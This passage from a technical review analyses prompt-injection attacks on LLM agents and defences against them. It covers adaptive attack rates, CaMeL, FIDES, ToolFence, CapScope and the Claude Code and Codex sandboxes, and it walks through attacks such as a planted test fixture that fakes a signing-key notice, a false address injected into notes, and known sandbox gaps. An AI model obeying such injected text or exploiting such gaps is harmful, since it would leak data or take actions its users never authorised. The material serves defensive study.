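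The paper's 96 percent figure for three wordings appears to come from drawing three different wordings out of the five. The paper doesn't list the five rates, but 100, 100, 60, 0 and 0 percent fit its published mean and spread. Of the ten ways to choose three wordings, nine include at least one that always works, and the tenth combines the 60 percent wording with the two that never work. The average is (9 × 1 + 0.6) ÷ 10, or exactly 96 percent. The same rates reproduce the paper's figures of 82 percent for two wordings and 100 percent for four.

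The arithmetic is correct for those five texts, but it depends on the attacker drawing from a very small pool without repeating a failed text. For an attacker writing new paraphrases with the same average success, 89 percent is a better estimate. That estimate also assumes the attacker chooses one of the two strongest tricks. The remaining trick, the configuration value, had a mean of 14 percent and a best wording of 70 percent, so its other four wordings must all have failed. An attacker who drew three of its five wordings at random would succeed 42 percent of the time.

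Finding a new attack was much harder. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new framings, and none worked in 130 trials. When they reworked some of the failed ideas using the wording of a successful page, a few began to work. The danger is therefore greatest after somebody publishes a working attack, because others can then adapt it with little effort.

Defences that rely on wording were just as fragile. A rule against sending the secret "in any form" stopped every leak in 120 trials, but a rule that listed the specific forbidden behaviours without that phrase allowed leaks in 49 percent. A small Llama model leaked the secret in 32.5 percent of trials with SecAlign and 21 percent with no defence. Identical runs could differ by about 13 points, so this doesn't show that SecAlign made leaks more likely, but it clearly didn't prevent them. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that SecAlign's developers trained it for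 answering in text, not for using tools.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the agent took only one step per trial. The ChatGPT product also resisted all 48 valid attempts at these kinds of attack, and outsiders can't determine why. The figures are better evidence about how to test an agent than about how vulnerable current products are.

### PIPETTE and its 40 weak spots

If wording matters so much, training a model on more attacks should help only when the attacks differ in substance. He et al. tested this with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33 percent. But when the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B separately on each tool's successful attacks, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was weaker. In the worst case, an unfamiliar attack succeeded against it in 47.5 percent of tests, compared with 27.5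 percent for the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

He et al. think an attack tool that finds one good trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, tends to reword it thousands of times. Their system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new strategy. It then trains the agent to check, before acting, whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it and whether each planned call serves the user's request. A further step compares how likely each word of the agent's output would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection or to obey it, and reinforces the words that are more likely under the instruction to ignore it.

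AgentDojo's standard attacks had average success rates of 0.48 and 0.43 percent against the hardened versions of two small models. Hardening didn't reduce benign utility, which rose from 62 to 65 percent for Qwen3-4B.

The harder test used two automated attackers that rewrote their text after each failure, with up to about 250 attempts per task. The table shows results for the stronger attacker on 40 pairs of user tasks and injected goals.

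| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5%, despite its built-in instruction hierarchy | None tested | 10.0% |

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose these 40 pairs because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore likely to be higher than for a random selection of tasks. The sample is also small. The 10 percent rate for GPT-OSS-20B is 4 of 40, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 23 percent.

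But the test may understate how often attacks can succeed, because the attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model whose prompts contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. Nasr and colleagues' success against MELON rose from 76 to 95 percent when their attacker knew the design. They also broke Meta-SecAlign in 96 percent of cases, while He and colleagues' attacker managed 12.5 percent. Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different set-ups and an undefended Llama-3.1-8B rarely carried out injected goals anyway. Still, the gap is too large to treat 10 percent as PIPETTE's upper limit, and He and colleagues say attacks might succeed more often with a larger budget.

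### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Academic groups mostly harden small open models against injection, but the agents people use at work often run on large commercial ones. Anthropic has published injection results in several system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) and in other posts.

| Model | Type of tool or test | Attempts | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
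| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

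With 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, injections never succeeded in the coding test but succeeded in most cases when the model operated a desktop. A buyer who reads only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of desktop use.

Success rates also depend on how attacks are counted. Anthropic ran the Opus 4.5 browser test with its own automated attacker and calculated the rate as a share of all the attacks the model encountered. If attempts were independent, a rate of 1.4 percent would give an attacker a 76 percent chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts. The true chance is probably lower, because some environments resist better than others, but it could still be far above 1.4 percent.

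Gray Swan, a security company, provided the general test, so its result depends less on Anthropic's choice of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that result and the browser result. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but a true success rate of 2 percent would still produce zero successes about 7 percent of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The table doesn't cover the newer models Anthropic has since released (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

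Outside researchers have measured some of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.3-Codex in LivePI and GPT-5.2 in the follow-up to the LLMail-Inject contest.

### Whether a low rate is enough

The developers' case is strong but limited. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic describes injection resistance across coding, computer use and browsing as the largest safety gain in Opus 5's agent tests. Most attacks that strangers post are crude compared with those of Nasr and colleagues, and four of the five models in the GitHub replay followed none of them. For an owner worried about an occasional hostile web page, choosing a resistant model probably removes most of the danger.

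A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explain that however many attacks fail, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The next attacker may try something the testers didn't think of, and the model has no fixed rule that would block it.

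The two positions are compatible, because a defense can make attacks succeed less often without making them impossible. Which matters more depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and how much harm one success does. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 2 percent success rate needs 35 tries for an even chance of at least one success. At 0.1 percent, the attacker needs 693. That number would deter someone typing issues by hand and give a maintainer time to notice the pattern, but a program that sends email could make 693 attempts in minutes.

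A company could reasonably accept an injection success rate of one in a thousand for an agent that sorts support tickets, since a wrong label is easy to correct. The same rate would be reckless for an agent that can email the customer database to anyone, because one success could expose every customer. Its owner needs a limit that holds even when the model follows the injection, such as a recipient allowlist.

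## CaMeL and the separation of control from untrusted data

CaMeL is a design for agents in which software outside the model checks every tool call. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assume that untrusted text can fool any model that reads it, so they give such models no tools.

CaMeL builds on the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the harness stores the summary under a name, and the privileged model can use that name to have the summary displayed without reading it.

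Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that the CaMeL researchers found in his Dual LLM pattern. Suppose a user wants a document sent to an address in some notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan is unchanged, but the document goes to the wrong person.

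CaMeL therefore adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program step by step:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries the labels over to anything derived from it.
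4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that inspects the labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these policies are Python functions.

The researchers call the labels capabilities, which gave CaMeL its name. Hardy's capabilities are grants to perform an action, whereas CaMeL's labels describe data.

The design also has a privacy benefit. The privileged model needs to be strong, which usually means using a cloud service, but it receives only the user's request. The quarantined model can be smaller and could run on the user's own machine, so the cloud provider never has to see the user's mail.

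### Meeting notes with a false address

Suppose a user asks an agent to "send the meeting notes to Bob at the address given in the notes". The file belongs to the user's team, which includes Bob. An outsider has emailed a "correction" to Bob's address, and a colleague has pasted it into the notes. The privileged model, which hasn't seen the notes, could write this program, adapted from an example of Willison's:

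```
notes = get_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes, type=Email)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Meeting notes", attachment=notes)
```

When the interpreter reaches the last line, it holds these values:

| Value | Content | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Meeting notes" | The user's request (trusted) | Anyone |
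| `notes` | The altered file | The notes file (untrusted) | The team |
| `address` | The outsider's address | The notes file, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | The team |

The policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient. The interpreter traces the address back to the notes file and finds that it isn't on the user's list of known addresses. It then asks the user to approve the message, or refuses the call if the policy doesn't allow approval.

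The interpreter does not detect that the address in the notes is false. Bob's real address would carry the same label and, unless the user had already listed it, prompt the same question. The user needs to know Bob's address or look it up before approving.

The outsider could also insert an address that is on the list, such as one belonging to a client whose account they have taken over. The message would pass that check, but a second policy could compare the recipient with the people allowed to read the attachment. This policy would block the message because the client isn't on the team.

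A policy protects only the values it checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a CaMeL-style program that requires an email's subject and body to be trusted but doesn't check the recipient. An injection in the source text can't change the subject or body, but the program takes the recipient's address from that text and sends the message even though the address is labeled untrusted.

### What an attacker can still do

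If the user asks only for a summary of the altered notes, the quarantined model writes it, and hostile text in the notes can make it include a false deadline or leave out a decision. No policy stops this, because displaying a summary isn't a consequential action. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such harms from their goals. But a user who trusts the summary might pay a false invoice themselves.

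Untrusted text can also influence which branch of a program runs. For example, a program might email a supplier if the notes say a project is approved, and the manager otherwise. An attacker who edits the notes can choose between the two emails but can't add a third action. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. The harm it can do depends on the most harmful branch in the program.

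Information can leak without appearing in any tool call. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels against their own system. One uses an indirect dependency between values, and the other uses an error that the attacker triggers. Anyone who can see whether a program continued or stopped may learn something about the data it was processing.

The labels are also reliable only if the user wrote the whole request. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the request, the privileged model treats the stranger's words as trusted.

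### How integrity and confidentiality labels work

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, a much older security method in which software attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data can go. An integrity label records whether someone untrusted could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Security researchers call the spread of an untrusted label "taint".

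Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, set out how labels combine. A value derived from several others takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- public + secret = secret

Labels can also list people. If Ana, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. An integrity label for the combined text includes everyone on either document's list. If the same groups can write to the two documents, any of the four people could have influenced the combined text.

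Costa and colleagues use these labels in two rules. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows data to leave through a channel only if every recipient has permission to read it. The second rule limits what a call can leak, but it doesn't prevent an injection from causing the call.

Narisetty and colleagues trace the first rule to Biba's integrity model of 1977. In one version, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer change anything above it. David C's advice on dropping a model's privileges follows the same principle.

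Under the first rule, an ordinary agent becomes nearly useless after it reads one email from a stranger. The email taints the whole prompt, and therefore every later call. Microsoft's system, FIDES, avoids much of this by hiding data. If a tool result is less trusted or more confidential than the prompt, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To summarise three emails and post the summary on Slack, the agent works in three steps:

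1. It fetches the emails into a variable.
2. It has a quarantined model summarise them into a second variable.
3. It posts the second variable to the person the user named.

The agent chose the tool and the recipient without seeing the emails, so both are trusted. A policy can then relax the first rule to let the message itself contain untrusted text.

FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to answering a question with yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, so a policy that rejects free text may still let the answer influence a decision.

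With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding the data alone was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used OpenAI's o1.

These results assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned description like the one in the WhatsApp attack would enter the prompt labeled as trusted.

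### SAMOS and labels at an MCP gateway

CaMeL replaces the agent's usual loop, which makes it hard to add to an existing product. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, which leaves the agent unchanged. The owner configures the host to connect to a gateway, which passes every call on to the MCP servers. Each tool has two labels, one for the confidentiality of what it reads and one for the confidentiality of where it writes, and each is either high or low. The gateway also keeps a label for the whole session and updates it after every call.

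Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the GitHub leak. When the agent reads the public issue, the gateway labels the session low. The injected text then directs the agent to a private repository, which is labeled high, so the gateway blocks the read.

An ordinary confidentiality rule would allow that read and block the later pull request, since only the pull request makes private text public. SAMOS blocks the read here, in effect treating public text as potentially hostile. That suits GitHub issues, but it would also stop a maintainer's agent from checking private code to answer a genuine bug report.

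The approach fits Atlassian's Jira less well, because a stranger's ticket is stored in a confidential system. If the tool that reads tickets has a high label, reading a hostile ticket does not mark the session as low. Preventing a leak would then depend on someone having labelled the ticket's reply field, which the customer can read, as low.

People have to label every tool by hand, which Ntousakis considers the main limitation. GitHub's file-reading tool can open both public and private repositories, so a single label doesn't describe it. The tool's developer would have to split it in two or make it report which kind of repository it has read. The thesis covers only this attack and gives no success rate.

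### What CaMeL costs to run

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe include CaMeL's published figures in their comparison of similar defences. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84 percent. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, which excludes harms such as false summaries. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. If both of CaMeL's models were priced the same as the undefended agent's model, CaMeL would cost about 2.8 times as much to run.

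The loss can be much larger with another model. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, ran CaMeL on Qwen3-max. It completed 43.1 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 66.3 percent for the undefended agent. On a sample of 200 cases, the average time rose from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds. They were promoting a rival system, but the result is plausible because CaMeL depends on the privileged model to write a correct program.

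Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies. Its policy for a tool that sends money requires the recipient to come from the user's request. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is too strict for a user who wants to pay whichever account is on a bill, and too lenient because it doesn't restrict the amount, which an injection could raise. *CaMeLoT* adds that the policies can't express requirements about the order of events over a whole task.

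Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI. But he is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will approve actions carelessly.

### Tasks that depend on what the data says

CaMeL works best when the privileged model can plan the task before any model reads the data. If a support worker asks an agent to "deal with ticket 4812", the right steps depend on what the customer wrote. The privileged model can't read the ticket, so it can't determine whether to issue a refund, change an address or do something else.

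Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls can complete it whatever the data contains. Sending the notes to Bob is close to data-independent, because only the address varies and the program can handle it as a variable. Completing today's items in a to-do app is data-dependent, since an item could require any tool. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation. The planner has to read the untrusted instructions to plan the work, and then it is no longer isolated from them.

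A program can use branches to handle alternatives the user can name in advance, such as adding an event to the calendar if an email is a meeting request. Branches don't help when a service has moved and the agent has to find its new address in updated documentation. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that agents must be able to revise their plans in such situations.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must adapt their plans and follow legitimate instructions from third parties. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with two models and 3.75 percent with a third, while undefended agents completed 63 to 75 percent. The PACE team was also promoting its own system, and a poor adaptation of CaMeL may explain part of the gap. But CaMeL completed 35 to 60 percent of tasks on AgentDojo in the same study, so AgentDyn's demands for changing plans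 and following third-party instructions probably explain much of the gap.

### Checking each call instead of the plan

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes distinguishing tool output that fills in a detail of what the user authorised from output that would add to it, which would let agents read first and plan later. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search result has to supply the file's name, which is a detail of that task. An instruction in the same result to send a copy to someone else would add to the task. Three other systems from 2026 also let the model read untrusted text and then check each call it proposes.

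ToolFence gives a separate model only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools. This model writes permissions, each specifying a tool, where its sensitive arguments must come from and how often the agent may use it. A request to pay a company 100 dollars produces permission for one payment of that amount to that company. Ordinary software then checks every call against these permissions. If the agent needs a call that no permission covers, another isolated model decides whether to add one.

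PACE also derives permissions from the request. In addition, it records where each value came from and checks whether untrusted or secret data could lead to a harmful effect.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) relies on the structure of tool results, in which an email's sender and body are separate fields, rather than on a plan or a list of permissions. It allows a recipient if the user named it or if a read-only tool returned it in a field meant for addresses. It refuses an address that appears only in the body of an email, though it can recheck the refusal with a fixed rule or a locally run model. SPILLWAY also removes text that looks like an injection before the agent reads it.

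The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of user tasks completed:

| Test | No defence | New system | CaMeL in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE on AgentDojo, gpt-5.6-luna, worst type of attack | 100% / 73.8% | 8.1% / 72.1% | 36.1% / 57.0% |
| PACE on AgentDyn, gpt-5.6-luna, worst type of attack | 19.5% / 74.8% | 0% / 73.6% | 0% / 0% |
| ToolFence on AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% / 66.3% | 0% / 64.3% | 0% / 43.1% |
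| ToolFence on AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3% / 62.4% | 29.4% / 61.1% | 35.2% / 40.1% |
| SPILLWAY on AgentDojo, average of three models | 30.5% / 54.0% | 0% / 52.2% | Not tested |

In every row, the new system completed at least 96 percent as many tasks as the undefended agent. CaMeL completed 64 to 77 percent as many in three of its four tests, and none in the fourth. But each team ran its own tests, with different models and attacks. CaMeL's two AgentDojo results, 36.1 percent and zero, differ so much that they probably reflect different policies or ways of counting an attack. Neither should replace the figures from CaMeL's developers.

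In AgentLAB, attackers spread their instructions over several records so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. According to the ToolFence paper, the system's reviewing model can then approve permissions that are too broad. In another test, removing this reviewer had little effect on attacks but cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 percent. Removing the checks on arguments raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. Most of the security therefore comes from checks that don't involve a model, while the reviewer helps the system complete more tasks.

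PACE's proofs don't fully cover the version in the table. That version can restore a call that the check on data paths had blocked, if the permissions allow it, which can undo the separation that the proofs rely on. The small loss of usefulness also may not hold for every set of tasks. On a subset of AgentDyn, PACE cut the share of tasks completed from 66.7 to 33.3 percent.

SPILLWAY's guarantee covers attackers who can write only free text. It doesn't cover someone who emails the user, because the sender also fills in the sender field and so can become an allowed recipient. Lim and colleagues tested this with 126 attacks and none succeeded, but only one of those attacks had worked against the undefended agent, so the result is weak evidence.

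Narisetty and colleagues warn that most results for defences of this kind come from fixed attacks. Such attacks had also made other defences look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty and colleagues tested an earlier permission system, Progent, against an attack written to mislead the model that sets its permissions. The attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for a standard attack. However, they used one small model, and the misleading wording may have made the attack less persuasive to the agent. PACE's developers ran an automated attack search that adapted to the defence. It failed in all 30 cases, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11 percent. Checks outside the model may well be harder to beat than detectors, but nobody has yet tested them as thoroughly.

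Some of these systems would also have difficulty with the false address in the meeting notes. ToolFence could write a permission that requires the recipient to come from the notes, as the user asked, and the outsider's address would satisfy it. Lim and colleagues discuss almost the same request. SPILLWAY first refuses an address found in the notes, then may ask its local model whether the user's task implies that recipient. The model could approve the false address for the same reason as the real one, unless SPILLWAY had already removed it as part of a suspected injection. CaMeL would at least ask the user. The user could avoid the problem by typing Bob's address into the request, or by having the agent take it from a contacts list that outsiders can't edit.

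## CapScope, sandboxes and least privilege for coding agents

An owner can often list in advance what an email assistant may do, but a coding agent has to write files and run commands to do its work. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why OpenAI could not use AppContainer, an isolation feature built into Windows. AppContainer suits programs whose exact needs are known beforehand, but Codex uses shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and whatever other programs the agent picks.

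It is also hard to tell from a command's name what it will do. A developer who lets an agent run pytest, a common program for testing Python code, also lets it run the project's own code, because pytest loads that code to test it. Anyone who can add code to the repository can therefore have it run under the permission to test. Withholding that permission is impractical because the agent would then have no way to check its repairs.

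CaMeL's method of planning before reading suits coding poorly, because an agent usually can't tell which line to change until it has read the code.

### Permissions fixed before the agent reads a file

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) present CapScope, which lets a coding agent read freely but limits what it can do afterwards. They added it to Pi, an open-source coding agent, for jobs in which an orchestrator agent hands parts of the work to sub-agents.

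1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, without their contents. It proposes the permissions that the whole task will need.
2. The harness checks the proposal and fixes it as a ceiling, the most that any agent may do during the task. It keeps the ceiling outside the model's context, so hostile text that an agent reads later can't raise it.
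3. When the orchestrator delegates a job, it also requests permissions for the sub-agent. The harness adds any that the role needs and the orchestrator forgot, then drops everything above the ceiling.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent that made it.

ToolFence also derives its permissions from the user's request. CapScope differs in giving each sub-agent its own set.

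Each permission is a capability with two parts, a type of action and a scope:

| Type | Scope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Paths that begin in a certain way | Any file under `tests/` |
| Write | Paths that begin in a certain way | Any file under `src/` |
| Exec | Commands that begin in a certain way | Any command starting with `pytest` |

In the paper's notation, a capability is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a type of action and φ is a test that accepts or rejects a call's arguments. The capability covers a call if the tool performs actions of type *e* and φ accepts the arguments.

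The harness resolves a path to its real location before comparing it with a scope, as Anthropic's repaired Git server does. It splits a compound command and checks each part, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't extend to a second command chained after it. It rejects any command that contains another command for the shell to run first. Programs that only search or list files, such as `grep` and `ls`, need no specific permission. Codex has similar but simpler rules, written by the user, which according to OpenAI allow, prompt for or forbid command prefixes outside its sandbox.

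Three rules govern the capabilities:

- **Mint** creates them. Only the harness can mint, and only from trusted input. If the ceiling turns out to be too low, the user can approve one more capability, which counts as a new mint.
- **Derive** narrows them for a sub-agent. The harness grants a requested capability only if the ceiling contains one of the same type with a scope at least as wide. Permission to write anywhere in `src/` can shrink to a single file there, but permission for one file can't grow to cover the folder.
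- **Invoke** uses them. A tool call runs only if the agent that made it holds a capability that covers it.

Every tool call that runs can therefore be traced back to a mint. The orchestrator can also grant permissions that it can't use itself. For example, the harness may limit the orchestrator to reading files but let it give a sub-agent write access within the ceiling.

CapScope's capabilities are weaker than the ones Hardy preferred because the model still names files by their paths, and the harness checks whether that agent may access them. An injection can change how an agent uses its permissions but can't add to them.

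### A signing key in the test output

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the design with a developer who asks for a login module's failing tests to be fixed. The ceiling allows agents to read the project, write under `src/`, and run pytest and a type checker. The orchestrator creates a runner, which may read the test files and run pytest, and later a patcher, which may edit source code.

An attacker has planted a fixture, which is supporting code for the tests. When the runner starts the tests, the fixture prints a fake notice from the build system. According to the notice, a signing key has changed and one of the source files needs a new value. The login module uses this key to prove that its access tokens are genuine, so an attacker who knows the key can forge tokens.

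Suppose the runner believes the notice and tries to write the new key. The result depends on the policy:

| Policy | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | Allowed | The target is an ordinary source file, and no rule mentions it |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | Allowed | The repair requires writing under `src/`, so every agent may do so |
| CapScope | Refused | The runner has no Write capability |

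A shared policy can't do better here, because removing write access from everyone would also prevent the repair.

The runner can still report the notice to the orchestrator, which might accept it and ask the patcher to change the key. If the patcher may write anywhere under `src/`, the harness would allow the change. A grant limited to the file under repair would block it, unless the orchestrator requested a new grant that included the key. Dividing the work between agents therefore protects the key only as long as the orchestrator doesn't assign the attacker's request as a task.

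### The experiment with 300 repairs

The researchers tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug, such as a wrong comparison in a fee calculation. They put hostile text in five places: the README, the AGENTS.md instruction file, a skill file, a source code comment and the test output. Each combination of project and place ran three times under each of four policies, for a total of 300 runs. Every run used qwen3.5-flash and divided the work among an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests.

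The text asked the agent to run one of the project's own utilities or write to a project file. Both actions could be legitimate in other tasks, but the repair required neither. Each left a distinctive mark on the disk, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if they found that mark after the run.

| Policy | Successful attacks, of 75 runs | Successful repairs, of 75 runs | Average time |
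|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

Under CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness blocked it in all but three of those. The harness's check, which runs outside the model, provided almost all of the protection.

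The fixed list looks useless in this test partly because of the attacks the researchers chose. It blocks familiar dangers such as reading password files, deleting folders or fetching pages with `curl`, and none of the injections involved these. It might well do better against the cruder attacks that strangers post on GitHub.

All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still work. A grant may be wider than the job requires, such as access to a whole folder for a change to one file. Injected text may also influence how the orchestrator describes a job, so that the harness grants the permission the attacker wants. In both cases the action has to lie within the ceiling. They don't say which explanation applies to each of the three runs, but the second fits attacks through AGENTS.md, since the orchestrator usually reads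 that file before it hands out work.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two of them, the first model call had left out permission to write source code, so the patcher couldn't apply the repair. In three others, the repair was correct, but the run hit the 900-second time limit and counted as a failure. In the last two, the runner worked out the correct change, but the orchestrator didn't pass it to the patcher. An orchestrator that acted more readily on a runner's suggestions would have completed more repairs, but it might also have passed on more of the attacker's requests.

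The average time more than doubled, mostly for reasons other than the check itself. The model tried again after a refusal in 27 of the 34 runs in which it had proposed the attacker's action. A user who was present could have stopped it at the first refusal. Five runs reached the time limit, which pulled the average well above the median of 208 seconds. Every run contained an injection, so the figures don't measure how much CapScope would slow down ordinary work.

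The security result also rests on only five small repairs and one model. Even if the runs were independent, three successes in 75 would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 1 to 11 percent, and repeated trials of the same five tasks are not independent. The researchers also used the same hostile text against every policy, whereas an adaptive attacker would target the orchestrator and request something the ceiling allows. The gap between 33 and 3 successes is too large to attribute to chance, but such an attacker might succeed more than 3 times in 75 runs.

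Dividing permissions would not help an agent that does the whole job in one session, because that agent would need all of them.

### What CapScope leaves to other defences

CapScope doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it holds. For example, a hostile comment in the file the patcher is repairing could lead it to make harmful changes there, since it needs permission to edit that file. None of the 15 attacks through source comments succeeded under CapScope, but only 4 of 15 succeeded under the shared policy, so this was not a demanding test.

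CapScope also does not keep data confidential. An agent permitted to read one file and write to another can copy text from the first to the second. The search programs that need no specific permission can also access files outside the agent's Read scope.

The most serious gap is that CapScope doesn't check what code does inside a permitted command, which weakens the paper's own example. A fixture is code that pytest runs with the user's permissions, so whoever planted it could have made it overwrite the signing key directly, without involving a model. CapScope would not have detected this, because the harness checks tool calls and the only tool call was a permitted one to run the tests. The check is more useful when the attacker controls only text that the tests print, such as an entry in a data file.

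A shell command can also send its output to a file. CapScope removes this redirection before it compares the command with the agent's scopes, so an agent without a Write capability might still change a file through a command it is allowed to run. Bouras and colleagues rely on a sandbox to handle this, as they do for the code that a command loads.

### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code has a sandbox for the shell commands that the agent runs. The operating system enforces it, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The limits also apply to any process a command starts, so they cover a fixture loaded by pytest.

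The table compares the default settings in Anthropic's documentation with those for Codex in OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* and *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| On from the start? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The same |
| What commands can read | Almost everything the user can | Almost everything the user can |
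| Network | No site until someone approves it | None |
| Protected files within the working folder | Agent settings, MCP configuration, editor settings, Git's hooks and configuration | The `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders |

The protected files include those that attackers changed in CurXecute and similar attacks. Claude Code has no setting to exempt individual protected files, so users can lift the protection only by turning off the file limits entirely.

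Both products let commands read files across the machine, including stored passwords and access keys. OpenAI allows this because compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from many places, so limiting them to the project would break many ordinary tasks. Users of either product can block access to particular files.

Claude Code's sandbox has gaps that users could easily overlook. It covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, while local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. On Windows, commands run without a sandbox unless the user works inside the Linux subsystem. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default continues without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside, and if an existing rule allows the command, it reruns without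 asking the user. A strict mode disables these retries outside the sandbox.

Published results mostly measure convenience. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's own use, because commands inside it no longer needed approval. Users are therefore more likely to keep the sandbox on, and a tired user has fewer requests to approve without reading. The 84 percent figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

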